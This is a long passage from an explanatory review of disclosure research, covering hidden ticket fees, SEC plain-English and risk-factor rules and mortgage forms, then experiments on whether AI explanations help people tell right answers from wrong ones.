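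Both groups in the 2015 experiment were shopping for the same seats. If late fees merely made people buy sooner, they would have taken tickets that the other group wanted, which would exaggerate the gap. An earlier StubHub experiment avoids this problem. In 2012, when late fees were the norm, StubHub showed full prices for 33 of 99 Major League Soccer matches, chosen at random. Visitors were about 12 percent less likely to buy tickets for those matches, and those who bought chose cheaper ones from the range on offer. With so few matches, chance alone would produce a difference in purchases that large about one time in thirteen. Fans could also have switched to a match that looked cheaper. But neither experiment has the other's weaknesses, and both found that people bought more when fees appeared late.

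Revealing fees late does not always raise sales. Blake and colleagues discuss a 2019 study by Markus Dertwinkel-Kalt and others, which covered more than 34,000 customers of a German cinema that hid its surcharge for 3D films until the checkout. More customers started to buy, but more dropped out when they saw the full price, and the two effects cancelled out. One possible reason for the difference from StubHub is that a cinema customer has only one surcharge to reconsider, while a StubHub customer has to work out the full price of every other seat.

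StubHub had shown its fees upfront for a year and a half while rivals such as Ticketmaster showed theirs late, and its 2015 experiment measured how much revenue this cost the company. Ticket buyers cannot avoid the fee, so this is not the "curse of debiasing" in Gabaix and Laibson's shrouding model, but showing fees upfront was still unprofitable. After the experiment, StubHub began showing fees late across the whole site. Sellers responded by listing better seats, since buyers had become more willing to pay for them. In August 2024 the attorney general of Washington, D.C. sued StubHub over hidden fees and manipulative design, according to deceptive.design, a website that catalogues such practices.

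### Sellers who use complexity to raise margins

Other sellers use a low listed price to draw shoppers towards a more expensive product. Jin and colleagues describe a 2009 study by Glenn Ellison and Sara Ellison of internet retailers that listed a low-quality product very cheaply on a price comparison site. When shoppers clicked through to a retailer's own website, the retailer persuaded them to buy a better version at a higher markup. Because the comparison site made the cheapest offer easy to find, retailers made sure it was not the one most people would want. Every price was accurate, but comparing the listed prices gave shoppers little idea of what they would eventually pay.

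Banks can do something similar with the return on an investment. Suppose a bank sells a $1,000 product that pays 8 percent a year for two years, or $160, unless a share index ends more than 20 percent below its starting level. In that case it pays no interest, and the customer loses as much as the index. If there is a one-in-four chance of such a fall, and the average fall is then 30 percent, the customer can expect to get back

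0.75 × $1,160 + 0.25 × $700 = $1,045,

which is about 2.2 percent a year. A savings account at 3 percent would return $1,061 with no risk. The bank has disclosed the whole formula, but "8 percent" is the part that customers can compare.

In 2017, Claire Célérier and Boris Vallée found that more complex retail investment products had higher headline returns and gave banks higher margins. Jin and colleagues note that the complex products were also worse for customers, and consider the pattern consistent with strategic obfuscation. Design costs could explain a higher price for a complex product, but not a higher margin after those costs. However, banks chose which products to make complex, and customers chose which to buy. Customers drawn to high returns might have accepted poor value from a simple product too, so we cannot tell from this pattern how much the complexity itself added to the margin.

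### What the price experiments add

StubHub's customers faced the same tickets and fees whichever display they saw, so the display must have caused the difference in spending. The evidence that contracts affect spending is weaker. Bakos and colleagues counted how many people opened a licence, but they did not vary the licences. Martínez, Mollica and Gibson varied the wording, but they measured memory, understanding and opinions, and their participants were not deciding whether to buy anything. It is well established that people rarely read contracts and that legal language is needlessly hard, but it is much less clear how much money either costs them.

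A lender could test whether a long contract hides its fees by giving half of its applicants a contract with "Total fees: $600" on the first page and the other half the forty-page version, then comparing how many in each group sign and how many look for a cheaper loan. Few lenders would want to publish the result. StubHub shared its data, but Blake and colleagues reported the effects on purchases and revenue only as percentage differences, to protect commercially sensitive information.

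Experiments on prices can also provide evidence of motive. A company that has always shown fees late may simply be following its industry, but StubHub measured what the late display was worth before adopting it for everyone. That is stronger evidence of strategic concealment than anything in the research on contracts or company reports.

### The US rule on ticket and lodging fees

Hotels have also disclosed fees late in the booking process. A 2017 study by Mary Sullivan, which Jin and colleagues cite, describes hotels that keep a mandatory "resort fee" separate from the room rate. Some travel websites ranked hotels by room rate alone and showed the resort fee only on the page for a particular hotel. A $100 room with a $40 resort fee would then appear above a $120 room with no fee.

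The Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer protection agency, addressed both markets in its Rule on Unfair or Deceptive Fees, which took effect on May 12, 2025. Businesses that advertise a price for live-event tickets or short-term lodging must now show the total, including every mandatory fee they can calculate in advance, more prominently than any other price. They can still list the fees separately and charge as much as they like. The rule requires disclosure, but unlike the duties that the forty-page loan contract satisfies, it specifies where and how the total must appear.

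Sellers may leave taxes, optional extras and shipping charges out of the total, as long as they disclose these charges before the customer agrees to pay. The shipping exception has little effect on electronic tickets, but the eBay experiments suggest that it would have a large effect if lawmakers extended the rule to ordinary online shopping.

If the StubHub result held in reverse, showing full prices would cut a ticket site's revenue by about 17 percent. A national rule would probably have a smaller effect, because some of the people who left StubHub when they saw the full price may have bought from a rival that still showed its fees late, and the rule removes that option. Resellers may also lower their prices once buyers can see the total. It is hard to separate these effects from changes in which artists were touring by comparing sales before and after May 2025, because the rule took effect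 nationwide on the same day. A better test would compare other states with those, such as New York, that already required full ticket prices.

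## Which remedies for overloaded disclosure have worked?

Most earlier remedies for overloaded disclosure gave disclosers more discretion than the rule on ticket and lodging fees does. The SEC, the US securities regulator, has at various times told companies to write plainly, summarise, and leave out what doesn't matter. It publishes their filings, so researchers can check how companies responded.

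### Plain language

A company that sells shares or bonds to the US public must describe the offer in a prospectus. The SEC's *Plain English Disclosure* (1998) required companies to write the cover page, summary and risk factors of each prospectus in plain English from October 1, 1998. They had to use short sentences, everyday words, the active voice and, where possible, tables or lists for complex material, and to avoid jargon and multiple negatives.

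The SEC's rule governed how companies wrote their sentences. After reading comments on its draft, the SEC decided against limiting the length of the summary or the number of risk factors, and against requiring companies to list the risks in order of importance.

McClane (2018), in *Regulating Substance Through Form*, examined 2,255 prospectuses for initial public offerings. A computer program counted how often each followed or broke the SEC's style advice and combined the counts into a score. Scores were steady or rising gently until the SEC announced the rule in early 1998. They then rose steeply, even in sections the rule did not cover, peaked in mid-2000, and drifted down. Scores for the management's discussion and analysis ended well below their level before the rule. Only the section on how the company would use the money it raised kept its gains.

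The rule also influenced annual reports, which it did not cover. Companies have most to gain from being understood just before they issue new shares, and *Regulation and financial disclosure* (Loughran and McDonald, 2014) found that after 1998 they were more likely to improve the style of their annual reports at that point.

These scores measure compliance with style advice, and a prospectus written in short, active sentences can still confuse an investor. McClane looked for signs of confusion in share prices. New shares often sell for less than they fetch on their first day of trading, and the gap tends to be larger when investors are unsure what the company is worth. McClane found a larger gap for companies that complied less with the SEC's rules, but the link between the gap and the plain-English score itself was not statistically significant.

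Companies are more likely to have lapsed because of weak enforcement than because of cost. A company that ignored the rule risked little more than critical comments from the SEC on its draft, and McClane found no sign that plain writing raised legal fees or slowed a sale. Clarity may even save money. *Does Readability of Financial Disclosures Affect the Bond Market?* (2016) estimates that a company with a fairly unreadable annual report would save about $440,000 a year on a $430 million bond if its report were of average readability. That is a tenth of a percentage point of interest, and some of the saving may be due to the company's complexity rather than its writing.

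A later attempt to improve style may have backfired. In 2003 the SEC warned companies against pasting boilerplate into the management's discussion. McClane compared the change in copying in that section with the change in other sections. If copying had risen from 30 to 34 percent elsewhere and from 30 to 37 percent in the management's discussion, for example, McClane would attribute the extra three points to the warning. Among the banks that managed the share sales and those banks' lawyers, copying rose more in the management's discussion than in other sections. Among the companies' own lawyers, the warning had no visible effect.

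McClane suggests that scrutiny made the drafters cautious and that wording that had already passed review felt safest. The comparison assumes that copying would otherwise have changed by the same amount in every section, which is uncertain because companies were also adjusting to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. But the warning did not stop the copying. The average prospectus also grew from just under 40,000 words in 1996 to just over 100,000 in 2010, so even an investor who found each sentence easier had far more to read.

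### Summaries

One remedy is to give hurried readers a summary and leave the full text for everyone else. Mutual funds in the US give investors a summary prospectus and file further details with the SEC. Tucker and Xia (2023), in *Promise & Peril of Plain English*, analysed all the summary prospectuses filed between 2010 and 2020. The summaries were long and getting longer, and readers needed at least a college education to read them.

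Riskier funds wrote summaries that were harder to read, while funds with good past returns wrote easier ones. As with company reports, this could be concealment, or risky strategies may take more explaining. Tucker and Xia think funds have an incentive to include everything because they fear being sued over a risk they left out.

In 2020 the SEC tried summaries in company filings too. A note by the law firm Akin Gump, *SEC Votes to Adopt Rule Amendments to Modernize Disclosures*, describes the changes to the rule on risk factors. *Limited Risk Disclosure Updates Despite Political and Economic Volatility* (Kingsley and Jaconi, 2026) followed 427 large US companies through their first five annual reports under the new rule.

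| What the 2020 rule asked for | What companies were doing by the fifth year |
|---|---|
| Disclose "material" risks, instead of the "most significant" ones | The average section had 32 risk factors and ran to 14.3 pages |
| Add a summary of up to two pages if the section exceeds 15 pages | 28% included a summary, which averaged 1.6 pages |
| Group the risks under relevant headings | Companies used five headings on average, but 75 of them put between 20 and 54 risks under a single heading |
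| Put generic risks at the end, under a heading of their own | Nearly a third had used this heading every year, although the SEC discouraged generic risks |

The average risk factor section was 12 pages long before the rule, according to *Form 10-K Risk Factor Disclosure Benchmarking* (Morrison, 2023). Companies had new pandemic risks to describe in the first year, but Deloitte and USC Marshall (2021) found no net decrease in length even after excluding those risks.

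SEC chair Paul Atkins described the same response in a February 2026 speech (*SEC Chair Atkins Discusses the Rise of Texas as a Delaware Rival*). He said some companies may have cut their lists to fewer than 15 pages, but many more kept a long list and added a summary on top. His source was a 2021 instalment of the Deloitte and USC research, so the speech does not independently confirm that research. Atkins had supported the 2005 rule that brought risk factors into annual reports, and recalled that he and his colleagues expected two or three pages.

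The threshold explains part of the result. It was above the average length, so most companies could ignore it. A company over the threshold had to either write two more pages or delete some risks. Writing two pages takes a lawyer a few hours, while deleting the wrong risk could lead to a lawsuit.

The summaries may have helped investors even though the documents got longer. If a company adds a two-page summary to a 30-page list, an investor who reads only the summary reads 28 fewer pages. Whether that investor learns what matters depends on what the summary contains. A summary that only repeats the titles of 32 risk factors would meet the page limit without telling anyone which risks are serious. Kingsley and Jaconi counted pages and headings but did not test readers.

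Some evidence suggests that the lists carry little new information. Companies must update their risk factors in quarterly reports if the risks change materially. In the first quarterly reports after April 2, 2025, amid sudden changes in US trade policy, 333 of the 427 companies reported no change. A company that has already warned about almost everything will seldom need to update its warnings, though some of the 333 may have been unaffected or may have recently filed an annual report.

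### Deleting requirements

The SEC is considering whether to require less disclosure. In January 2026 it invited comments on Regulation S-K, the rules that govern most of what US companies disclose outside their financial statements. Mondaq's *SEC Soliciting Comments on Potential Deregulation of Public Company Disclosures* cites a 2015 survey about proxy statements, the documents that shareholders receive before a vote. Investors thought the ideal length was 25 pages, but the actual average was 80.

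On November 13, 2026, the SEC (2026) proposed to cut what companies disclose about executives' pay. Companies would typically report on only the chief executive and the finance chief, instead of five or more executives. They would have to report an executive's perks, such as personal use of a company jet, only if they totaled at least $150,000, up from $10,000. Three new tables would replace the four main ones, and the comparison of pay with performance would use a simpler figure instead of a complicated calculation.

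Some of these changes would make the document easier to read, but others would remove facts. Investors lose little if they can take total pay from one table without first learning how the company calculated "compensation actually paid". But they would no longer learn about a chief executive's $140,000 of private flights, or about an operations chief who earned more than the finance chief. Both kinds of change would shorten the document, so its page count would not show whether a cut was good or bad.

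Investors also use required facts to compare companies. Alvarez & Marsal (2026), a consultancy, reports that some institutional investors warned the SEC that comparable pay disclosures depend on detailed rules. If each company reports only what it considers important, two companies with the same pay practices could publish figures that can't be compared.

The Pulitzer Center's *U.S. Regulator Proposes Another Blow to Corporate Transparency* objects to a separate SEC proposal from September 2026, which would end the federal rule that makes companies publish shareholders' proposals. Journalists also use these proposals to investigate companies, and one in 2021 led the agribusiness company Bunge to make a commitment on deforestation. The same package would end a duty to send shareholders an annual report, on the grounds that the financial information is already in the 10-K. As the Pulitzer Center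 points out, the annual report is easier to find and usually easier to read, so removing duplicate information can remove the version that ordinary readers could follow.

*Remarks by Chair Atkins on Disclosure Reform and Shareholder Proposal Policy* (Atkins, July 2026) discusses a broader idea from the comment letters, a "materiality overlay" that would let companies omit any required information that is immaterial. Atkins expects market forces to bring out whatever else investors want. This resembles the unravelling argument and has the same weakness. An investor who finds nothing on a subject cannot tell whether the company had nothing important to report or chose to withhold something important.

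Atkins himself doubts that companies would use the freedom, because he hears that they are reluctant to remove old disclosures or to omit what their peers include. Investors may not let them either, a point the law firm Morrison & Foerster (2026) made about an earlier proposal, from May, to scale back pay disclosure for most public companies.

None of these proposals has a measured result yet. The case for deletion is still stronger than the record of the other remedies suggests, because new rules caused most of the growth in annual reports and only the SEC can withdraw them. But it would help to know who uses an item before deleting it.

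### Courts

When someone complains about a document, courts can apply the buried facts doctrine, which treats a hidden or scattered fact as undisclosed. Of the remedies discussed here, only this one directly targets strategic complexity. It also gives companies a reason to put related facts together.

The doctrine is less useful as a guide to writing. A lawyer cannot know in advance how much scattering of facts a judge will accept. The company whose cross-referenced appendix satisfied a court protected itself by adding references and did not need to shorten anything. The doctrine's effect on company reports is also hard to measure, because judges developed it case by case, which leaves no starting date for a before-and-after comparison.

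Other legal risks push companies to disclose more. An investor can show that a company omitted a risk just by searching the document, but to show that the company buried a risk, the investor has to argue about how people read. A cautious lawyer will therefore prefer a list that is too long. In *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), which Atkins quotes, the Supreme Court limited material facts to those with a substantial likelihood of mattering to a reasonable investor. Justice Thurgood Marshall warned that a lower standard could lead managers to bury shareholders in "an avalanche of trivial information".

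Judges have also tried to discourage boilerplate. US law protects companies from some lawsuits over wrong forecasts if the forecasts came with "meaningful" warnings. McClane cites several rulings that generic warnings do not qualify, including one from 2004 that rejected a "boilerplate litany" of risks. These rulings give companies a reason to add specific warnings, but companies can do so without removing the generic ones.

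In his February speech, Atkins suggested two ways to change this. The SEC could rule that a company is not liable for failing to mention widely publicised events that are likely to affect most companies. Alternatively, the SEC or the company could separately publish a standard list of general risks, such as natural disasters and new legislation, and annual reports could refer to it. Tucker and Xia propose something similar for mutual funds, which would not be liable for leaving a risk out of a summary if they disclosed it elsewhere. Nobody has tested these ideas, but unlike the plain-English and summary rules, they address the reason companies keep long lists.

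### Formats tested on readers

US mortgage forms offer better evidence, because regulators tested them on consumers. In 2007, James Lacko and Janis Pappalardo of the Federal Trade Commission found that about half of the borrowers they tested could not find the loan amount on the old forms. Borrowers answered 80 percent of questions about a loan correctly with the researchers' prototype form, compared with 61 percent with the old forms.

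The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau then developed its own forms, revising each draft after watching consumers and lenders use it. In a final test with 858 consumers, people who used the new forms did 29 percent better on questions about a sample loan than people who used the old ones. Lenders have had to use the new forms since October 2015. The forms put the interest rate, the monthly payment and the cash needed at closing in the same places for every loan, so borrowers can compare offers more easily.

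The tests show that people can find and understand the terms when asked to, but not that borrowers end up with cheaper loans. The bureau's 2020 review found that the forms helped consumers locate and compare terms, but the evidence on whether borrowers shopped around more was inconclusive.

In *Simplification of Privacy Disclosures* (2016), Omri Ben-Shahar and Adam Chilton found much less benefit from simplifying privacy notices. They asked people to take a survey about their sexual behaviour, a topic that gave respondents a strong reason to care what happened to their answers. Respondents saw a conventional privacy notice, one rewritten according to experts' recommendations, or a short warning label that highlighted the most worrying practices. The simpler versions had little or no effect on how well people understood the notice, how much they revealed, or what privacy they expected.

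These results are compatible. People in the mortgage tests had to answer questions from the form, so its design determined how easily they found the answers. People taking a survey want to get to the questions, and a better notice cannot help those who ignore it. The same problem would affect software licences, which only one or two shoppers in a thousand open.

A home buyer can also act on the information, for example by asking another lender for a quote, whereas someone who learns that a survey will share their answers can only accept that or leave. Ben-Shahar and Chilton's result is therefore good evidence against relying on simpler wording alone, but it is weak evidence about a standard price table that people use to choose between offers.

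### Banning vagueness

A regulator could also require precise statements. *Spin Doctors* (2021), by Sönke Deversi, Alessandro Ispano and Peter Schwardmann, reports a laboratory experiment on vague disclosure. Senders knew a fact that receivers wanted to learn, and under some rules they could make statements that were true but imprecise. When the experimenters banned vague statements, some senders stopped disclosing altogether.

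Silence may still mislead buyers less than vague claims do. Suppose a seller's product has a quality of 3 on a scale from 1 to 10. If vague claims are allowed, the seller can truthfully say "at least 3", and a naive buyer who assumes the middle of the range will guess 6.5. If the seller must be either precise or silent and chooses silence, the same buyer will guess 5.5, which is still too high but closer to the truth. Buyers who later discover the truth may also learn to distrust silence. Jin and colleagues found that receivers learned this much faster than they learned to cope with complexity.

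A ban on vagueness works better alongside a duty to disclose. The fee rule combines the two, since a ticket seller must give the total price and can't replace it with "fees may apply". Requiring a specific answer is harder when the discloser doesn't know it. A company that expects a lawsuit to cost between $10 million and $50 million would mislead investors if it had to give a single figure, so a good rule would require the range and the reason for it.

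### Machines that read for people

Software could read long documents for people who can't get through them. McClane suggested in 2018 that this might eventually make rules about style obsolete, because a machine can condense a badly written document as easily as a well-written one. Boilerplate even helps, since a program can compare standard sentences across thousands of filings and pick out the ones that differ.

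In *Bloated Disclosures* (2023), Kim, Muhn and Nikolaev used ChatGPT to summarise company disclosures and measured "bloat" as the percentage reduction in length. A 10,000-word text cut to 2,000 words would be 80 percent bloat. They reported that the summaries explained share-price reactions better than the originals did, and that bloated disclosures were associated with less efficient prices and greater information asymmetry.

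They withdrew the paper on October 9, 2025. One of them had independently tried to replicate the main results using the approach the paper described, and the new analyses did not support the reported findings. The paper is therefore no longer evidence that the summaries help investors or that bloat harms markets, but the failed replication does not show that such summaries are useless.

Even if the replication had succeeded, the measure would still be flawed because it treats everything the model leaves out as surplus. If a model summarised the forty-page loan contract and left out the $45 documentation fee, the measure would count a material fact as bloat. A better test would start with a list of facts readers need and check how many appear in the summary.

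Companies also adapt to machine readers. In *How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening* (2023), Sean Cao, Wei Jiang, Baozhong Yang and Alan Zhang estimated the share of a company's readers that were machines from automated downloads of its filings. Companies with more machine readers produced filings that were easier for software to process. In 2011 Loughran and McDonald published a list of words that signal bad news in financial documents, and many investors' programs came to use it. Companies with many machine readers then cut back on those words, compared with words that only an older, general-purpose list counts as negative.

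A program that counts negative words would rate a report as more positive if the company avoided those words, even if its business had not changed. Language models are harder to game this way because they don't depend on a fixed list of words, but companies can run the same models on their drafts and revise until the summary is favorable. Machine reading could still save people a great deal of time, but it doesn't remove a company's motive to conceal.

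### Why some remedies work

These remedies would have different effects on the forty-page loan contract. A plain-English rule would turn the "disbursement adjustment" into a "charge for paying out your loan", but the borrower would still have to find four charges and add them up. A summary rule might produce a list of the four charges with no total. Cutting requirements could leave the smallest charge undisclosed. If the law protected borrowers the way the buried facts doctrine protects investors, a court might eventually decide that the lender had buried its fee, but only after the borrower had paid. A standard form with a box for total fees would put "$600" on the first page.

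The box works because the regulator has already decided which fact matters, so lenders cannot fill it with boilerplate and inspectors can check it without debating what counts as clear. The plain-English and summary rules left securities issuers to choose what to emphasise, and gave them little reason to leave anything out. Issuers wrote less clearly when enforcement was weak, and they kept their lists long while omitting an item was riskier than including it.

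The reader also has to be looking for the fact and able to act on it. Total prices influence ticket buyers because buyers see them while choosing seats, whereas a privacy notice interrupts people who want to do something else. Regulators can test whether people will use a disclosure before a rule takes effect, but the test has to resemble the real decision, because people who understand a form when questioned about it might not read it otherwise.

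The successful formats have so far dealt with content that is easy to standardize. Every mortgage has an interest rate and every ticket has a total price, so the same box works on every form. A company's risks can't be added up into one figure, and the most important one may be something that no regulator thought to put on a form. A fixed format could hide that material fact by leaving no room for it, and someone who knows the business would still have to choose what to put first.

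## Do AI explanations help people tell right answers from wrong ones?

A lender can print its total fee in a box because it knows the figure. Someone who asks an AI system a question wants to know whether the answer is right, but often nobody knows that yet, so the system can only explain its answer and leave the user to judge. Almost all the experiments on whether explanations help users judge have tested a model's explanation of its own answer, so they apply less directly to adverse action notices and system cards.

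An explanation can fail by increasing false acceptance, which is when a reader accepts a wrong AI output. But a reader who rejected everything would avoid false acceptance entirely, so researchers also need to measure discrimination, which is how much more often a reader accepts right outputs than wrong ones.

Suppose users accept 60 percent of an AI's right answers and 50 percent of its wrong ones. If an explanation raises these figures to 80 and 70 percent, users agree with the AI more but are no better at telling right answers from wrong ones, because the gap between the two rates is still 10 points. If the AI is right 80 percent of the time, however, the share of answers they judge correctly still rises from 58 to 70 percent, because most of the additional answers they accept are right.

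In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations made people 2.1 points more likely to follow right advice or override wrong advice in one comparison, and 3.8 points more likely in another. According to the paper, these gains shouldn't be taken as a sign that people could tell the difference, because the effect of explanations on how often people followed advice didn't measurably differ between right and wrong advice.

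### Seeing how a model works

Before chatbots, many researchers expected people to catch a model's errors more easily if they could see how it worked. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model that added up amounts for each feature, such as $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot. Some participants saw these amounts, while others saw only the price it predicted. Both groups got the same predictions, so any difference in their behaviour came from whether they saw the amounts.

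In the first experiment, which had 1,250 participants, those who saw the workings of a simple model were better at predicting its prices. On ordinary apartments, they followed its advice no more closely than people who saw only the prices from a more complicated model. The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model priced it far too high because it gave so much weight to bathrooms. People who could see the workings stayed closer to this inflated price than people who couldn't, even though their screens showed the cause of the error.

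A second experiment with lower prices gave the same result. In the third, participants wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model, and seeing the workings no longer did any measurable harm. In the fourth, some participants also saw a warning that an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The workings again made people worse at correcting the model when they saw no warning, but made no significant difference when they did.

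Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the model's figures overloaded people, who then failed to notice how odd the apartment was. The experiments did not track what people looked at, but overload fits the results, since both making a prior estimate and seeing a warning would draw attention back to the apartment. If they are right, even a short disclosure can overload people. The model in the fourth experiment used only two features, and the information shown about its workings was accurate and relevant.

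### Agreeing with right and wrong answers alike

Large language models explain their answers in fluent prose, which can persuade readers. Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, asked 308 people eight difficult factual questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. For each question, participants saw an answer from a fictional AI called Theta, which was right half the time. Some answers came with a one-paragraph explanation, some with links to three sources, some with both, and some with neither.

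| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | -11.0 points |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | -4.6 points |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | +5.2 points |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | +3.0 points |

Without explanations, participants accepted Theta's wrong answers more often than its right ones. The researchers had chosen questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong, so the wrong answers often sounded more plausible. Explanations increased acceptance of both. The increase was larger for right answers, but Kim and colleagues report that the difference was not significant. Participants also rated the explanations as justifying right and wrong answers about equally well (5.52 and 5.51 out of 7).

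Sources, by contrast, made people more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones. Yet 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on a link. When Theta was wrong, participants who clicked gave the correct answer 37.0 percent of the time, compared with 24.2 percent for those who had links but didn't click. The people who clicked may have been more careful anyway. The sources were real and mostly accurate. Several participants said that the mere presence of links made an answer more credible, so bad sources could do harm.

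Participants were also less likely to accept a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself, as three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers did. One stated that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Participants accepted 69.7 percent of wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3 percent with consistent ones. The contradictions weren't assigned at random, so those three questions may have differed from the others in other ways. Even so, most people accepted an answer that its own explanation disproved, and a model that wrote more consistently would remove the clue that helped the others notice the error.

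Explanations also increased agreement when participants could study the same facts as the AI. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026), 320 people predicted whether a student would pass a course or whether someone earned more than a certain amount. They saw a table of facts about the person and a prediction from OpenAI's GPT-4o. Some also saw an explanation, which the researchers had told the model to make neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive.

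The explanations made people rely more on the AI's predictions, whether right or wrong, but did not significantly change how often people were correct, even though participants learned the true answer after each round. The more persuasive explanations may also have slowed people down and made them worse at telling right predictions from wrong ones. That result comes from analyses the researchers did not plan in advance, so it needs to be replicated.

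In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people checked an AI's answers against a document. An explanation from a language model made them faster, but they relied on the answers more and missed more of the wrong ones. Passages retrieved from the document also saved time, and balanced speed and accuracy better for simple checks. For complicated checks, people may have been more accurate with the whole document. A retrieved passage shows readers some of the evidence, while an explanation gives them the model's interpretation of it, which they may accept without checking if they are in a hurry.

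### Whether longer explanations help

When a language model chooses an answer, it also assigns the answer a probability, which users do not normally see. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared these probabilities with people's confidence in the answers. The 301 participants read explanations from three models, now several generations old, and estimated how likely each answer was to be right. The researchers measured two gaps between the people and the models.

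The calibration gap is the difference between how well the models' probabilities match the accuracy of their answers and how well people's estimates do. Someone who is 70 percent confident in each of a hundred answers is well calibrated if about 70 of them are right. The models' probabilities were much better calibrated than people's estimates, and on multiple-choice questions people mostly erred by trusting the models too much.

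The discrimination gap is the difference between how well the models' confidence separates right answers from wrong ones and how well people's confidence does. Given one right and one wrong answer picked at random, the models assigned the right one a higher probability about 75 to 78 percent of the time. People who read the standard explanations were more confident in the right one only about 59 to 60 percent of the time, when guessing would give 50 percent. The models' probabilities therefore contained useful information about their reliability that their explanations did not convey. In disclosure law terms, this looks like a material fact left out of a long, cooperative-sounding answer.

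Steyvers and colleagues then varied the length of the explanations for 179 of the participants. Long explanations typically had 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones had 24 to 34. A third version gave no reasons, only a sentence such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]." People were more confident in answers with short explanations than in answers with none, and most confident in answers with long ones. But longer explanations didn't make them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. On the measure above, they scored 54 percent with long explanations and 57 percent with none.

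People were much less confident when the first sentence was "I am not sure" than when it was "I am sure", whatever the model's actual probability. To simulate a system that expresses doubt only when doubt is warranted, the researchers kept only the ratings for which the stated certainty happened to match the model's probability. Both gaps narrowed, but this exercise doesn't show that a working system would do as well.

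Participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve, because they could now recognise a doubtful answer but did not know a better one. When people overruled the model, they were right 33 percent of the time, while the model was right on 39 percent of the same questions. Being better at recognising doubtful answers is more useful to someone who can look up the answer, ask an expert or put off the decision.

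A medium-length explanation might work best if long ones create false confidence and bare answers give readers nothing to examine. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 24 professionals 15 critical-thinking questions with answers and explanations from OpenAI's GPT-5, and asked whether each response was correct. Readers recognized wrong responses 25 percent of the time when the text was short, 54 percent when it was medium and 31 percent when it was long. They recognized correct responses 71 to 81 percent of the time, depending on length.

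This is too little evidence for a rule about length. Each question came with a text of only one length, and only seven of the responses were wrong, an average of about two per length. A single tricky question could produce much of the pattern. With so few participants, the plausible range for medium texts is 36 to 71 percent, which overlaps the ranges for short and long texts. The longest text had 150 words, so the experiment is also weak evidence about documents many pages long.

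The researchers created the errors by changing only the conclusion and leaving the reasoning intact, so a careful reader could have noticed that the two did not fit. Some did, and one remarked on "a switch at the end". But readers missed most of the errors in the short and long texts, even though the evidence was in front of them, as it was with the population of Brazil.

### Arguments for and against an answer

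Before answering, many recent models generate a reasoning trace, a long text that works through the problem. Developers often show users a summary of the trace. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) compared traces and summaries with two kinds of explanation that a model wrote after the answer was known. One argued that the answer was correct, and the other gave arguments for and against it.

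The 125 participants had finished high school and judged answers to mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a very difficult engineering entrance exam. They knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. Each person saw one kind of explanation, or none, for eight answers from the model DeepSeek R1, four of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement.

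| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided explanations persuade people without informing them, and that only two-sided explanations help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures only partly support this. People accepted wrong answers least often with two-sided explanations. But they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones with every kind of explanation than with none, and traces helped as much as two-sided explanations. Summaries also made people more likely to accept right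 answers and less likely to accept wrong ones, an effect Palod and colleagues attribute only to two-sided explanations. Only one-sided explanations increased acceptance of wrong answers, and by less than four points.

All these differences could be due to chance. Each percentage comes from about 100 judgements by 25 people, so a seven-point gap between two groups is unremarkable. The paper's results include no significance tests. The experiment is a reason to test two-sided explanations on more people, but it is weak evidence that such explanations work or that traces don't.

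There is a good argument for trying two-sided explanations. A model can usually write a fluent case for a wrong answer, and a reader who sees only that case has nothing to compare it with. A two-sided explanation has to include an objection, which may point the reader to the error. But a model can also invent a convincing objection to a right answer. Participants who said they already knew the solution judged 80 percent of answers correctly without an explanation and 61.5 percent with arguments on both sides. This comparison probably involves few judgements, since the researchers chose people who could not solve most of the problems.

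Participants also said whether each explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. They found 83 percent of the one-sided arguments helpful but only 56.5 percent of the traces, even though a different model wrote the arguments after the AI had answered. When people found a trace helpful, they accepted 87 percent of the answers and judged 56 percent correctly. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted 36 percent and judged 67 percent correctly. Unhelpful traces may have signaled wrong answers, so the feeling of understanding did not necessarily cause the mistakes. But, as in the jargon experiments, readers' satisfaction was a poor guide to what they had learned.

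### When checking is cheap

Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld argued in 2024 that explanations rarely help people outperform an AI because they don't help people verify its answer. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) cites their argument while reviewing several studies in which explanations made people agree with AI systems whether or not the systems were right. If Fok and Weld are correct, explanations should work better when they make errors easy to find.

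Mazes are a good way to test whether explanations help people tell right answers from wrong ones, because a drawn solution is easy to check. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) reports five experiments in which 731 people tried to find the exit of a maze with advice from a simulated AI that was right about 80 percent of the time. Some saw only the exit the AI suggested. Others also saw its path highlighted on the maze, and when the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall.

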